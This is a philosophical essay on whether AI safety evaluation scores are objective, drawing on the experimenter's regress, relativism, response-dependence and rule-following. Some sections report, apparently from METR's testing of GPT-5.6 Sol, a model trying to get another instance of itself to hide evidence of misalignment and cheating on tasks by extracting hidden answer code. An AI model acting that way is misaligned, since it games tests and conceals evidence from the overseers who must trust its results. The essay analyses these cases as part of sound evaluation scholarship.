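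A written biology exam is not a basic source, though perception may be. Evaluators can check the exam against a laboratory trial using their eyes, their memories and some statistics, none of which comes from the exam. The sceptic relies on the same sources in everyday life. The phrase "things they accept" makes P2 ambiguous. If it includes what evaluators see for themselves, P2 is true, but it is equally true of checks in other fields, such as plumbing. If it means only the standards and verdicts of the evaluation community, the laboratory trial is a counterexample.

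### The experimenter's regress

The circle looks more troubling when the disputed source is a new instrument. The sociologist Harry Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves, the faint radiation that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts accelerating masses give off. In the late 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with large aluminium bars. A passing wave should make a bar vibrate very slightly, so he looked for vibrations in two widely separated bars at once. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, reports that Weber's rate of detection was about 1,000 times what calculations from Einstein's theory suggested, and that six other experiments found nothing.

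The six failures would count against Weber only if the other detectors were good enough to find the waves. A good detector gives the right result. The right result depends on whether there are waves of that strength to detect, and to find that out, physicists need a good detector. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2016) recalls that he had already argued in his first paper on the subject, in 1975, that replicating the experiments could not alone settle the matter. Voleti (2021), in *Experimenter's Regress*, notes the regress's similarity to the problem of the criterion.

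Not every instrument raises the problem. Collins also followed a scientist who struggled to build a copy of a powerful laser, but everyone agreed that a working laser should be able to vaporise concrete. In a 2016 paper, Franklin and Collins quote Collins's comment that here "the circle was readily broken".

Nothing so obvious was available for Weber's bars. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) reports that each critic had an ambiguous result, which could mean either that there were no such waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. The physicist Richard Garwin was the first to publish an unequivocal rejection of Weber's claim, and others then spoke out too. The dispute never ended for Weber and his supporters, but Collins thinks it ended for others through forceful interpretation, a kind of social negotiation, because the results alone could not end it.

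The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that calibration and the analysis of errors had given physicists good reason to reject Weber's claim. The critics put pulses of known energy into their own bars and detected them. Neither Weber nor critics who used his method of analysis could detect such pulses. The critics exchanged data and programs to confirm one another's results. Some also applied Weber's method to their own data, in case it explained the difference in results, and still found no waves.

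There were also faults in Weber's own work. He admitted that a programming error had generated false coincidences between his detectors. He also reported coincidences between two detectors in data that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. A real wave would have passed through both at almost the same time, so his procedure could evidently produce coincidences without any wave. This is strong evidence against his claim because it does not depend on whether his critics' detectors were good.

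Collins (1985) answers in *Changing Order* that calibration need not have ended the regress. He points out that an artificial pulse is only a substitute for a gravitational wave, and physicists could have argued about whether a bar responds to both in the same way. Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the calibration. Instead, he conceded that his critics' method was better at finding short pulses and inferred that the real pulses must be longer than they expected. Another experimenter, Ronald Drever, had looked for longer pulses and found none.

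Weber had also suggested that a wave might release energy already stored in the bar, which would make the detector far more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Drever tested this by injecting pulses too weak to detect, to see if the bar would amplify them. In two months, none became detectable. Weber could always have proposed another effect, so Collins is right that the results did not force him to give up his claim. But each proposal brought a new prediction, and Drever could not choose how his bar would respond.

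The end of the dispute supports Collins more than Franklin's list of errors might suggest. Critics had accused Weber of adjusting the threshold above which a vibration counted as a signal. In 1976 he published evidence that his result held across a range of thresholds, and nobody replied. Franklin himself takes the silence as a sign that Weber had lost all credibility on the subject. Collins adds that only one of the six replications escaped criticism from other physicists. By then, scientists were deciding which arguments deserved an answer partly by their opinion of Weber, although they had formed that opinion largely because of his errors.

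The two positions have moved closer. Collins denies ever calling Weber's critics irrational or replication impossible. In their joint paper, Franklin and Collins agree that nobody can now believe that the acceptance of scientific results has no social component, and they say they still disagree about historical method and what the scientists intended. Franklin also considers the case unusual. In *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the substitute signal is clearly suitable in most experiments, and that physicists work hard to establish its suitability when it is in doubt.

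The biology test is more like Weber's bars than the laser. The question writer puts an error into a protocol and so knows what the test-taker should find, much as physicists who sent a calibration pulse into a bar knew what it should detect. But evaluators can dispute whether repairing a protocol on paper resembles helping a novice in a laboratory, just as physicists could dispute whether a pulse resembled a gravitational wave. A trial in which novices try to grow a culture is closer to the laser, because people can generally agree on whether the culture has grown.

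Experimenters can also limit their own influence on a result. Levine and Garwin, in *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector*, list absolute calibration, a full simulation of the apparatus and "hands-off computer analysis" among their design criteria. Later teams in the field went further and secretly planted false signals in their own data.

### Where to break the circle

The general argument behind the regress has two premises, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states roughly as follows:

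1. We can know that a belief from a source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
2. We can know that the source is reliable only if we first know that some beliefs from it are true.

If both premises are correct, nobody can know anything. Using one source to check another only postpones the problem, because sources are finite and people eventually return to one they have already used. The main replies reject different premises.

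Foundationalists hold that some beliefs have support that does not come from other beliefs. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, rejected the second premise because he thought people know directly, by common sense, that their faculties are reliable. But common sense is itself a source of belief, and relying on it to establish its own reliability seems no better than trusting a guru because he says he can be trusted. A more modest foundationalist rejects the first premise and starts from ordinary observations. "The culture grew" is a plausible starting point, but "this exam measures uplift" is a theory that needs evidence.

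Coherentists object to the word "first". On their view, people learn at the same time that a source is reliable and that its particular results are true, when their whole system of beliefs fits together well enough. Chang's epistemic iteration is a version of this view in which the process unfolds over time. James Van Cleve objects that a coherentist can follow the same steps as Roxanne, the only difference being that the coherentist's knowledge appears at the end of the reasoning instead of at the beginning. A coherentist can answer that a good system contains results that might not have fitted. For example, several methods might have given different freezing points for mercury. This answer is persuasive, but it relies largely on the chance of failure, which coherence alone does not provide.

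Reliabilists reject the first premise. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable source, whether or not anyone has shown that the source is reliable. On this view, a standard can be grounded before anyone proves it, and the village with a single untested thermometer can know the temperature if the thermometer is accurate. Richard Fumerton objects that people could then use perception to justify perception, which he finds absurd. Even if he is wrong, a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which tests are reliable, and reliabilism implies only that some of them may be.

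Ludwig Wittgenstein offered a further reply in his last notebooks, published as *On Certainty*. He wrote that people's questions and doubts depend on exempting some propositions from doubt, "like hinges on which they turn". Crispin Wright developed this into the view that people are entitled to trust certain things without evidence, since otherwise no inquiry could begin. Duncan Pritchard objects that this supports trust only on practical grounds. A sceptic can agree that people have to get on with their lives and still deny that they have any reason to think their assumptions true.

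In an evaluation, the general trustworthiness of memory and computer records might be what Wittgenstein called a hinge, something that inquiry has to exempt from doubt. Evaluators can doubt a particular log, but they cannot run a test while doubting every log. The assumption that a model's score on a written exam predicts how much it would help someone in a laboratory is not a hinge, because specialists doubt it and carry on testing. An evaluator who treated it as one would be avoiding an experiment that could test it.

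### Relativism about justification

A relativist accepts that nobody can defend a set of standards without relying on it, and concludes that evidence justifies a belief only relative to some community's standards. The best-known version is David Bloor's strong programme in the sociology of knowledge. Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, explains that its followers study social influences on all beliefs, not just false ones. This method is sensible because a historian should explain why physicists believed Weber's critics as well as why Weber believed his own claims. It also leaves open whether the critics had good reasons, since good reasons can be among the causes of a belief.

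Bloor also defended the stronger claim, written with his colleague Barry Barnes in 1982, that they could attach no sense to the idea that some standards are really rational, as distinct from locally accepted. If they are right, no standard may have any grounding beyond acceptance.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian attacked such views in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* quotes him, the relativist wants people to stop saying that evidence justifies a belief and say only that it does so according to the system they accept, and adds that no facts make one system more correct than another. A standard example is Galileo's dispute with Cardinal Bellarmine, who gave Scripture authority on questions about the heavens. The relativist says that each man's belief was justified according to his own system, and that there is nothing more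 to say about who was right to believe what he did.

Boghossian objects that the standards are general claims about justification, for example that a certain kind of observation supports a certain kind of belief. If no particular claim about justification is true without qualification, the general ones are not either. The relativist would then be asking people to guide their beliefs by claims he considers untrue, and it is hard to see why anyone should care what follows from them. In a later reply to critics, Boghossian says the central difficulty is taking "a genuinely non-absolutist attitude" to the standards.

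One relativist answer, which Kusch defends, is to replace unqualified claims with relative ones, as physicists did with motion. They stopped asking whether something moves absolutely and began asking whether it moves relative to a frame of reference. A frame of reference is not a claim, so it cannot be false. A relativist could similarly treat a standard as a policy for forming beliefs instead of a general truth about evidence. This deals with the complaint about untrue claims but makes the other complaint harder to answer. If a developer adopted the policy of believing whatever favours its own model, the relativist could say that others reject the policy, but not that it is a worse guide to the model than theirs.

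Other relativists do not replace ordinary claims with relative ones, so Boghossian's objections to replacement do not apply to them directly. Wright's *Fear of Relativism* (2008) sets out "assessment-relativism", on which the truth of a claim can vary with the person who assesses it as well as with the occasion on which it is made. John MacFarlane has developed this approach for claims about knowledge. "The evaluators know that the model is safe" could then be true relative to a lenient assessor and false relative to a strict one. Ram Neta's *In Defense of Epistemic Relativism* (2007) criticises Boghossian's arguments and defends a thesis very similar to the one Boghossian attacked.

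Philosophers still disagree about how strong the case against relativism is. Leiter (2026), in *Boghossian Report, Appiah, and relativism, redux*, discusses a report on the humanities by a group that included Boghossian. The report calls the case against relativism "overwhelming". Leiter objects to that description because the views of Rudolf Carnap and W. V. Quine, two of the most influential philosophers of the last century, also bear on the question. Boghossian had explained that the report uses "relativism" for the narrow view that epistemic values always depend on moral or pragmatic ones. Someone could refute that view without refuting the view that evidence depends on a community's standards of evidence.

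Even if standards are relative to a community, not every result depends on what the community accepts. Weber and his critics agreed that coincidences produced by a programming error are not evidence of gravitational waves. By that shared standard, the error in his program counted against him, and neither side had chosen to put it there. Bloor could reply that a community's acceptance also decides how a standard applies to each new case, but he would need a separate argument about rules to show this.

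### Accepting evidence and making it evidence

P2, the claim that evaluators must accept a piece of evidence in order to use it, is almost a truism. It is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that acceptance makes something evidence. A doctor who distrusts a laboratory report will not base a treatment on it. But the report is evidence about the patient's blood because of what happened to the sample, whether or not the doctor trusts it.

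Weber accepted the coincidences generated by his programming error until he learned of the error. If his acceptance made them evidence, they were good evidence of gravitational waves at first and stopped being so when he changed his mind. It is much more plausible that they were never good evidence and that he found this out. Something can also be evidence before anyone accepts it. If a log contains signs that a model was deliberately answering badly, it is evidence against a reassuring score even if nobody has opened it.

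This verdict on Weber does depend on what physicists now accept about his program, as the sceptic may reply, but that only applies the same truism to a later judgement. A claim about Weber's program can rely on things physicists accept without being a claim about what they accept. Similarly, someone who says that it rained last night relies on her memory, but her statement is about the rain and is false if the night was dry.

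Chisholm, Alston and Collins describe what people have to rely on when they try to establish something, so their arguments support only the truism. Alston says explicitly that his result does not limit what people can know. To reach the stronger claim, the sceptic needs a further theory, such as Barnes and Bloor's relativism, and has to answer the objections to it. Properties that consist in how suitable people judge may be an exception, since the judges would then help to settle the facts. But that would follow from the nature of the property, not from P2.

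P2 therefore does not support P3, the premise that passing a check shows only acceptance. Evaluators must trust a laboratory's records before they can learn anything from them, but they then learn how the novices did, and the result may not be the one they wanted.

### What the sceptic keeps

The sceptic is right that no evaluation can have full reflective justification, but neither can chemistry, history or the sceptic's own argument. The lack of it is therefore no special reason to distrust safety evaluations.

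Evaluators also cannot always persuade someone who rejects what they rely on. Weber defended his results until he died in 2000. A developer could similarly insist that the novices in an unfavourable trial were unlike real ones, and then find fault with the next trial. Developers have a commercial reason to do this. At some point, other people have to decide that the objections no longer deserve an answer. They may be right, but they may also stop too soon and miss a good objection.

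Evaluators can accept the distinction between using evidence and making it evidence without knowing whether they have any. Their trust in a biology test is well placed if the test tracks uplift, but they may feel just as confident if it does not. If nobody has run a check that a bad test would probably have failed, the sceptic can fairly say that the field has accepted the test without finding out whether it works.

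## Properties that judgement detects and properties that judgement settles

A test can show that evaluators are wrong only if their judgements don't themselves settle what is correct. Judgements clearly don't settle whether a cell culture grew, but they may settle whether a reply is offensive, since a remark that could never offend anyone is hardly offensive. If safety were like offensiveness, it would seem hard to deny P1, the premise that accepted judgements determine which scores are correct. Evaluators therefore need a way to tell which properties their judgements detect and which they settle.

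### Euthyphro's question

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks Euthyphro whether the gods love pious actions because they are pious, or whether the actions are pious because the gods love them. Both men accept that the gods love all pious actions and no others. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains, they disagree about what makes an action pious. Socrates thinks the gods recognise a quality that the action already has, while Euthyphro thinks their love gives the action that quality. The same question arises when raters all call a reply offensive, since their judgement could either detect that the reply is offensive or make it so. Even a perfect match between their labels and the offensive replies would be consistent with both answers.

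Philosophers call a concept response-dependent if whether it applies to something depends on how people respond to that thing. "Funny" and "fashionable" are clear examples, while "red" is disputed. Accounts of this dependence differ. According to *Response-Dependence Theories*, Mark Johnston explored the view that "red" refers to a disposition in things to look red in suitable conditions. Philip Pettit instead locates the dependence in how people acquire a concept. People use their responses to pick out a property, which may exist whether or not anyone responds to it. For instance, they learn the word "hot" by touch, but an oven would be hot even if no one felt it.

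Crispin Wright's version bears most directly on P1, because he contrasts judgements that determine which things a concept applies to with judgements that merely reflect it. *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and & self-knowledge* (2004), a set of lecture notes, explains his test. It starts from an equation of roughly this form:

x is F if and only if, in conditions C, a suitable judge would believe that x is F

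Wright requires the description of C to be substantial, so it cannot just mean "whatever it takes to get the answer right". It also must not assume that things are F or not F independently of anyone's judgement. Finally, Wright requires that people can know the equation a priori, which here means by understanding the concept, without doing experiments.

Wright thinks that "red" passes when the conditions C are that the judge sees the object in plain view and in normal light, pays attention, and has no doubts about the viewing conditions. "Pear-shaped" fails because C must require the object to keep the same shape while the judge checks it from several sides, and that requirement already assumes that the object has a shape independently of the judge.

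As a rougher version of the test, evaluators can ask whether all suitable judges could be wrong even when they are well placed to judge. If so, judgement only detects the property. If not, the property may be judgement-settled, meaning that a thing has it because suitable judges would judge that it does. However, judges who never make mistakes may just be excellent detectors, as the gods are on Socrates' view. The property is judgement-settled only if the concept of that property, rather than the judges' record, explains why they cannot be wrong.

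Johnston's main objection to Wright suggests a second check. We can explain John's belief that an apple is red by saying that it is. If "the apple is red" is equivalent to "suitable judges would believe that it is red", we should be able to replace the first claim with the second in that explanation, but then the explanation no longer works. Johnston concludes that Wright's account fails for colour, although someone could deny that equivalent claims are always interchangeable in explanations. Evaluators can still ask whether a property helps to explain people's judgements of it. The quality of a model's advice explains a lot about why novices succeeded, but it explains almost nothing to say that something nauseated people because it was nauseating.

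### Why a panel can be wrong about what judgement settles

A judgement-settled property depends on what suitable judges would say, so an object nobody has ever seen can still be red. Hindriks (2006), in *Acceptance-dependence*, contrasts such properties with ones that depend on how people actually respond. He imagines a game in which a team scores a goal if and only if the referee calls one. If someone bribes the referee to call a goal she does not believe in, the score still changes. Hindriks calls concepts like this game's "goal" acceptance-dependent and considers them less objective than concepts like "red".

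P1 requires the second kind of dependence, which offensiveness does not have. Suppose a panel labels a reply harmless because none of the raters recognises that it contains a slur. Readers who knew the slur would find the reply offensive, so the label is wrong, even if offensiveness consists only in how suitable readers would judge the reply. Accepted labels can therefore be mistaken even about a property that judgement settles.

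Some parts of an evaluation work like the referee's call. A model belongs to OpenAI's "High" class if the company puts it there, as it did with ChatGPT agent. Other parts are more like constitutional law. Hindriks argues that a law that conflicts with the US constitution is unconstitutional whatever the Supreme Court is inclined to say. Where the text leaves the question open, the Court has a choice, and its actual ruling settles the matter. Similarly, a labelling policy that forbids instructions for making nerve gas covers some requests whatever a panel says, and the panel's rulings may settle some borderline ones. This assumes that a written policy can determine the answer for a request nobody has considered, which some philosophers of language doubt.

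Paul Boghossian's objection to Wright shows why not everything can depend on acceptance. Wright suggested that facts about people's mental states partly depend on their own judgements about them. Boghossian replied that if judgements constitute a fact, there must already be facts about what those judgements are. Similarly, even if evaluators' agreement makes a system safe, as the constitution reading of the consensus argument holds, whether they agree would still be a fact that doesn't depend on acceptance. A report that the field accepts a standard would be false if most evaluators privately doubted it.

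### Five properties under the test

Offensiveness probably passes Wright's test. We can describe suitable readers as fluent, attentive and familiar with the people a reply mentions, without presupposing that the reply is offensive. If no such reader would find anything wrong with the reply, it is hard to say what would make it offensive. But readers from two communities may fit this description and still react differently, in which case calling the reply offensive may be incomplete until we say to whom.

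"Harmful request" can mean a request whose answer is likely to injure someone, or a request that a chatbot ought to refuse. In the first sense, every suitable judge could be wrong. For example, a panel of chemists might agree that a mixture is inert when it gives off a poisonous gas. In the second sense, the label also includes a view about how much injury, insult or annoyance justifies refusing. Labelling a request for ways to insult someone depends mostly on that view, while labelling a request for a chemical recipe also depends on how likely the recipe is to injure someone.

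The uplift a model gives a novice fails the test for much the same reason shape does. Conditions that guaranteed a correct judgement of uplift would have to rule out help from other sources and ensure that the novices would have done worse without the model. Stating those conditions means already assuming that the model makes some definite difference, regardless of what anyone thinks.

All suitable judges could also be wrong about whether a model is disposed to deceive, because the model may deceive people only in situations that nobody has tried. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, takes this possibility seriously in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told METR about incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR took some comfort from how overt the bad behaviour was.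 It writes that it might worry more if later models showed far less bad behaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

People still decide what the word "deceive" covers, for instance whether leaving out an important fact is enough. Wright also thinks that people's opinions about their own intentions partly settle what they intend, although their behaviour can sometimes override those opinions. This gives evaluators little reason to trust a model's account of its own intentions, because Wright's claim is about what people believe, and a deceptive model's statements may not match whatever it has in place of beliefs.

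The last example, an acceptable level of risk, is easy to confuse with an accepted one. Acceptance settles which limit a company has adopted, but not whether that limit is reasonable, because everyone who accepted it may have underestimated the damage an accident would do. Philosophers disagree about whether moral truths are independent of what fully informed and thoughtful people would think, and so about whether such people could all accept too much risk. But evaluators rarely have full information, so they can be wrong on either view.

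### A factual claim and a threshold

The claim that a model is safe combines a measurement with a value judgement. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls an empirical hypothesis about a cause or correlation "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. Her examples include the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Researchers can measure commutes and survey commuters, but they also have to decide whether well-being consists in pleasant feelings, satisfaction with life or functioning well.

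Suppose a trial finds that 5% of novices complete a laboratory task with ordinary web search and 8% complete it with the model's help, an uplift of 3 percentage points. A developer who tolerates 5 points will call the model safe in this respect, and a critic who tolerates 2 will not. They can agree on the measurement and still disagree about the verdict, but changing the limit would not change the uplift.

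The philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished judging how far something meets a given standard from endorsing that standard. Evaluators could likewise write "if safe means an uplift below 2 points, this model is not safe" without committing to any particular limit. Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose the standard, and that value judgements arise throughout a study. In the trial, evaluators would have to choose the novices and the task, and decide whether a nearly successful attempt counts. She adds that researchers learn about values from their factual work. For example, developmental psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to children's well-being because they knew how institutions affected orphans.

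Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies that whoever sets the standard can consult the researchers, so dividing the labour need not waste their knowledge. He also argues that the conditional form helps to address Alexandrova's own worries about "imposition", where researchers use a standard that the people they study have good reason to reject, and "inattention", where researchers do not notice that they have made a value judgement. A conditional makes the value judgement visible to readers.

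Peters's proposal has a practical advantage for safety evaluations because a reader who prefers another limit can reuse the measurement. But a conditional can include only the value judgements that its writer has noticed. An evaluator who reports a plain refusal rate may not realise that the rate gives help with an insult the same weight as help with a poison. Alexandrova recommends that researchers look for such assumptions, check whether a result holds across the disagreements about them, and consult the people concerned. In the trial, if the limits people seriously defend run from 1 to 2 points, an uplift of 3 points exceeds them all, so the verdict holds even if the dispute is never settled.

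### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol mainly to estimate its 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time, not how long the model itself can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

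METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and its estimate depended heavily on how it scored the cheating attempts.

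| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, solves it honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if evaluators leave out the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. When a model cheats often on the longest tasks, the choice among these rules has a large effect on the estimated horizon. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all of METR's data for several informative long tasks, which helps to explain why the interval extends beyond five years of full-time work.

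METR decided what to call cheating and how to score it, but not whether the model extracted the hidden code or how many tasks it solved honestly. The gap between the three estimates also depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol behaved in these tests, because a model that never cheated would get the same figure under all three rules. METR's own choices may have affected that behaviour, since it believes that prompts and task wording can influence how often models cheat. It may also have missed some cheating, in which case its count is wrong even if everyone accepts it.

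There are also reasons to choose one scoring rule over the other, and they depend on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who wants to know what the model can do without cheating has reason to count cheating as failure, although this may understate the model's ability if it could have solved the same tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success suits someone who cares only whether the model passes the test, but it is a poor measure of whether the model can write the software, because finding a leaked answer takes a different skill.

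METR's usual scoring rule gave a figure of 11.3 hours, but METR wrote that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This judgement relies partly on scores that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI also had to approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. None of this makes the usual rule wrong, but it does mean that METR thinks a rule it accepts can fail to measure a capability, and so that accepting a rule is not enough to make a score correct.

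### Whether "constructed" means "not objective"

Critics of the phrase "ground truth" often say it hides many choices. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, argue that people must decide what to observe, which features to record, which labels to allow and who assigns them. Other decisions would have produced different reference labels for the same task. The paper extends the argument from crowdworkers' votes to expert opinions, synthetic data and direct measurements, which require someone to choose an instrument and decide where to put it.

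These choices can cause problems when nobody records them. A well-known dataset labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its makers labelled those of unknown edibility as poisonous, and the dataset no longer shows which ones they were. In another case, undocumented processing had made a set of medical scans artificially easy to work with, and a model's performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans.

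Both cases support the call for better records, but neither rules out an objective truth about the mushrooms or the scans. Whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its chemistry and on human bodies, not on its class in the dataset. The fall in performance mattered because the new scans did not share the fault in the old ones. Högberg and colleagues also describe a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars, which counted a crater as fresh only if there were pictures from before and after the impact. They write that it probably mislabelled some "genuinely fresh" craters, which can be true only if a crater's age does not depend on the catalogue.

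Högberg and colleagues have a better example in a program that sorts the surface of Mars into types of terrain. It was 74% accurate with 14 types, and a new version reached 92% after researchers merged these into 5 broader types. Högberg and colleagues say that neither set of labels is the right one until we know what it is for, such as choosing a landing site. That seems correct, but choosing the 14 types does not determine which of them a particular slope belongs to, or how often the program gets it wrong.

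"Objective" can mean involving no human choices, a standard that no label or thermometer reading meets. It can also mean being right or wrong regardless of what people accept, and a constructed label can be objective in this sense, as the planted errors in ProtocolQA show. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Florian Jaton argues that data are never raw and that the truth drawn from them is therefore "never totally objective". That conclusion follows only if "objective" means involving no human choices.

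Högberg and colleagues do not need the stronger reading to support their recommendations. They want researchers to state the contexts in which a set of labels is reliable, build several sets for the same problem and compare the results. The comparison would help evaluators find out which of their conclusions depend on a particular choice.

Rebecca Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, goes further, arguing that measuring instruments help to constitute what people observe and that benchmarks shape what models appear to be. When she asked Google's LaMDA model about the importance of family, its answers varied with whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". She takes this as a sign that the answers depended on the wording rather than on a stable underlying attitude. If so, a single score for how much the model values family would largely reflect the evaluator's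 choice of wording. But the instability is itself a fact about the model, which Johnson found by varying the question. Her example gives good reason to doubt that the model has a particular attitude, but much weaker reason to think that evaluators could give it one by accepting that it does.

### When raters see different harms

Disagreement between raters can reveal information that a majority vote hides. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) review research that treats this disagreement as meaningful instead of as noise. They distinguish two senses of "bias", statistical deviation and prejudice. If the group's average counts as the truth, a rater whose labels are far from it is statistically biased. But that rater may belong to the community that a remark targets and understand the remark better, and the average may reflect prejudice.

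A rater who disagrees with the others may have detected something they missed. Other disagreements come from different values, or from different ideas of what the label is for. In one experiment that Fleisig and colleagues describe, people were less willing to say that something broke a rule, such as a dress code, than to say that it had the features the rule prohibited. They seem to have considered what would happen to the person who broke the rule. Raters deciding whether a request is harmful may likewise consider whether the user deserves a refusal.

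Raters' demographics do not always explain why they disagree. In one study of hate speech, race was an important predictor of disagreement but gender and education were not. Raters' social media use and their opinions on whether toxic online content is a problem also helped predict their labels. Differences in these opinions seem to reflect values more than knowledge, although people may hold the opinions because of what they have seen.

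When raters disagree, evaluators can learn more by giving them the information they lack. If the majority change their labels once someone explains the history of a phrase, the minority had probably noticed a real feature of the reply. If the disagreement persists, there may be no single correct label, as Fleisig and colleagues accept.

Suppose 30 of 100 raters belong to a group that a chatbot's reply mocks. All 30 call the reply offensive and the other 70 do not. If any fluent adult is a suitable judge, the result is a 30–70 split. If a suitable judge has to know how people use the reply's wording against this group, perhaps only the 30 qualify, and their verdict is unanimous. Evaluators cannot use Wright's equation to choose between these descriptions of a suitable judge. They also have to make a value judgement about whom the chatbot should avoid offending.

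Evaluators who take a majority vote make this decision implicitly. Fleisig and colleagues report that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers hire raters, were disproportionately white and young, and that combined labels agreed disproportionately with white raters. They add that people differ in what they know about a task and in what they stand to lose from a model's decisions. Alexandrova writes in *Can the science of well-being be value free?* that the legitimacy of the science of well-being depends on making value judgements openly, involving the relevant parties, and paying attention to conflicts between values. The same procedure could justify a definition of offensiveness but not a claim about uplift, because consulting people about a model does not change how much it helps a novice.

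Keeping every rater's label also creates problems. Evaluators still have to tell dissenting raters from careless ones. Including a few cases on which no reasonable person would disagree can help. Asking small communities for many labels can burden them without benefiting them. A chatbot also has to give one reply, even when raters are split 70 to 30. Fleisig and colleagues note that researchers have no way to judge a single output except by its similarity to the combined label, and that most perspectivist studies still test their models against averaged labels. Evaluators could publish the split, as Peters's proposal would allow, but someone would still have to decide whether offending the smaller group is reason enough for the chatbot to reply differently.

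## How a standard applies to cases nobody has judged

Evaluators agree on a guideline using a limited number of examples, and then apply it to requests that nobody has labelled. This is awkward for P1, the premise that accepted judgements determine which scores are correct, because nobody has yet accepted a label for a new request. If the guideline already determines the right label, the evaluators can get it wrong. To defend P1, a sceptic has to say that the right label is whatever the evaluators later accept. The best-known argument for that view comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy.

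### Plus and quus

Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" she has always meant "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise

All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of the two numbers and that her memory is perfect, but he asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. Kripke calls the suggestion that she meant quus wild, but thinks that if it is false, some fact must make it false.

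She might say that she learned a general instruction, such as to count two heaps of objects together. But she has applied the word "count" to only a limited number of heaps, so the sceptic can ask what she meant by that too. She might say instead that she meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems with this reply. Some numbers are so large that she would die before she could add them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if dispositions determined meaning, 28 would be the right answer to the question as she understands it. Finally, the meaning of "plus" concerns what she should say, not just what she is disposed to say.

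Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about a person makes her mean one thing rather than another. Kripke finds it "insane and intolerable" to infer that nobody ever means anything. On his reading, Wittgenstein avoids this conclusion by asking when people may say that Jones means plus, instead of what makes it true that he does. They may say so if his answers agree with theirs often enough and are not bizarre when they differ. Whatever seemed right to a person who had always lived alone would be right, because she would have no community to correct her. An evaluation team applies a similar test when it drops raters whose labels rarely match the panel's.

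### Can everyone misapply the rule?

Other people can correct one rater, but it is less clear who can correct the whole panel. In a 1980 book, Crispin Wright accepted that nobody can, writing that for the community itself "there is no authority, so no standard to meet". This is the version of the community answer that would support P1.

Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, objects to the view that the correct use of a word is whatever the community is disposed to say, because people often make the same mistakes. On a dark night, he might call a cow a horse because it looks like one, and so would anyone with similar eyesight. The whole community is therefore disposed to call such cows horses. On this view, "horse" would mean "horse or horsey-looking cow", and nobody would have made a mistake. A defender could count only the dispositions people have in good light, but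 would then need a way to pick out the good conditions. Once the defender has one, Boghossian sees no obvious reason to bring in the community at all.

The same thing can happen with the request set. Suppose a guideline classifies help with secretly tracking a partner as harmful, and a user disguises such a request as a question about a lost phone. Every rater falls for the disguise and labels the request harmless. On Wright's earlier view, they have applied the guideline correctly. But if someone showed them what the user was doing, they would probably say that they had missed a harmful request, not that the guideline had changed.

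Simon Blackburn doubts that a community is better placed than an individual. Its members have also answered only a limited number of questions, so their answers fit deviant rules too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that if the trouble with a solitary person is that whatever seems right to her is right, a community has the same trouble. In *The individual strikes back*, Blackburn (1984) says that nobody can seriously deny that correct and incorrect uses of words differ in some way. Philosophers disagree about how to understand that difference.

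John McDowell thinks the community view conflicts with what people ordinarily mean by a concept. As Marie McGinn explains his objection, people take a concept to apply to some things and not others whether or not anyone has ratified the pattern, and without this nobody could mean anything by a word. In *Wittgenstein on following a rule*, McDowell (1984) calls the consequence of Wright's reading "a kind of idealism".

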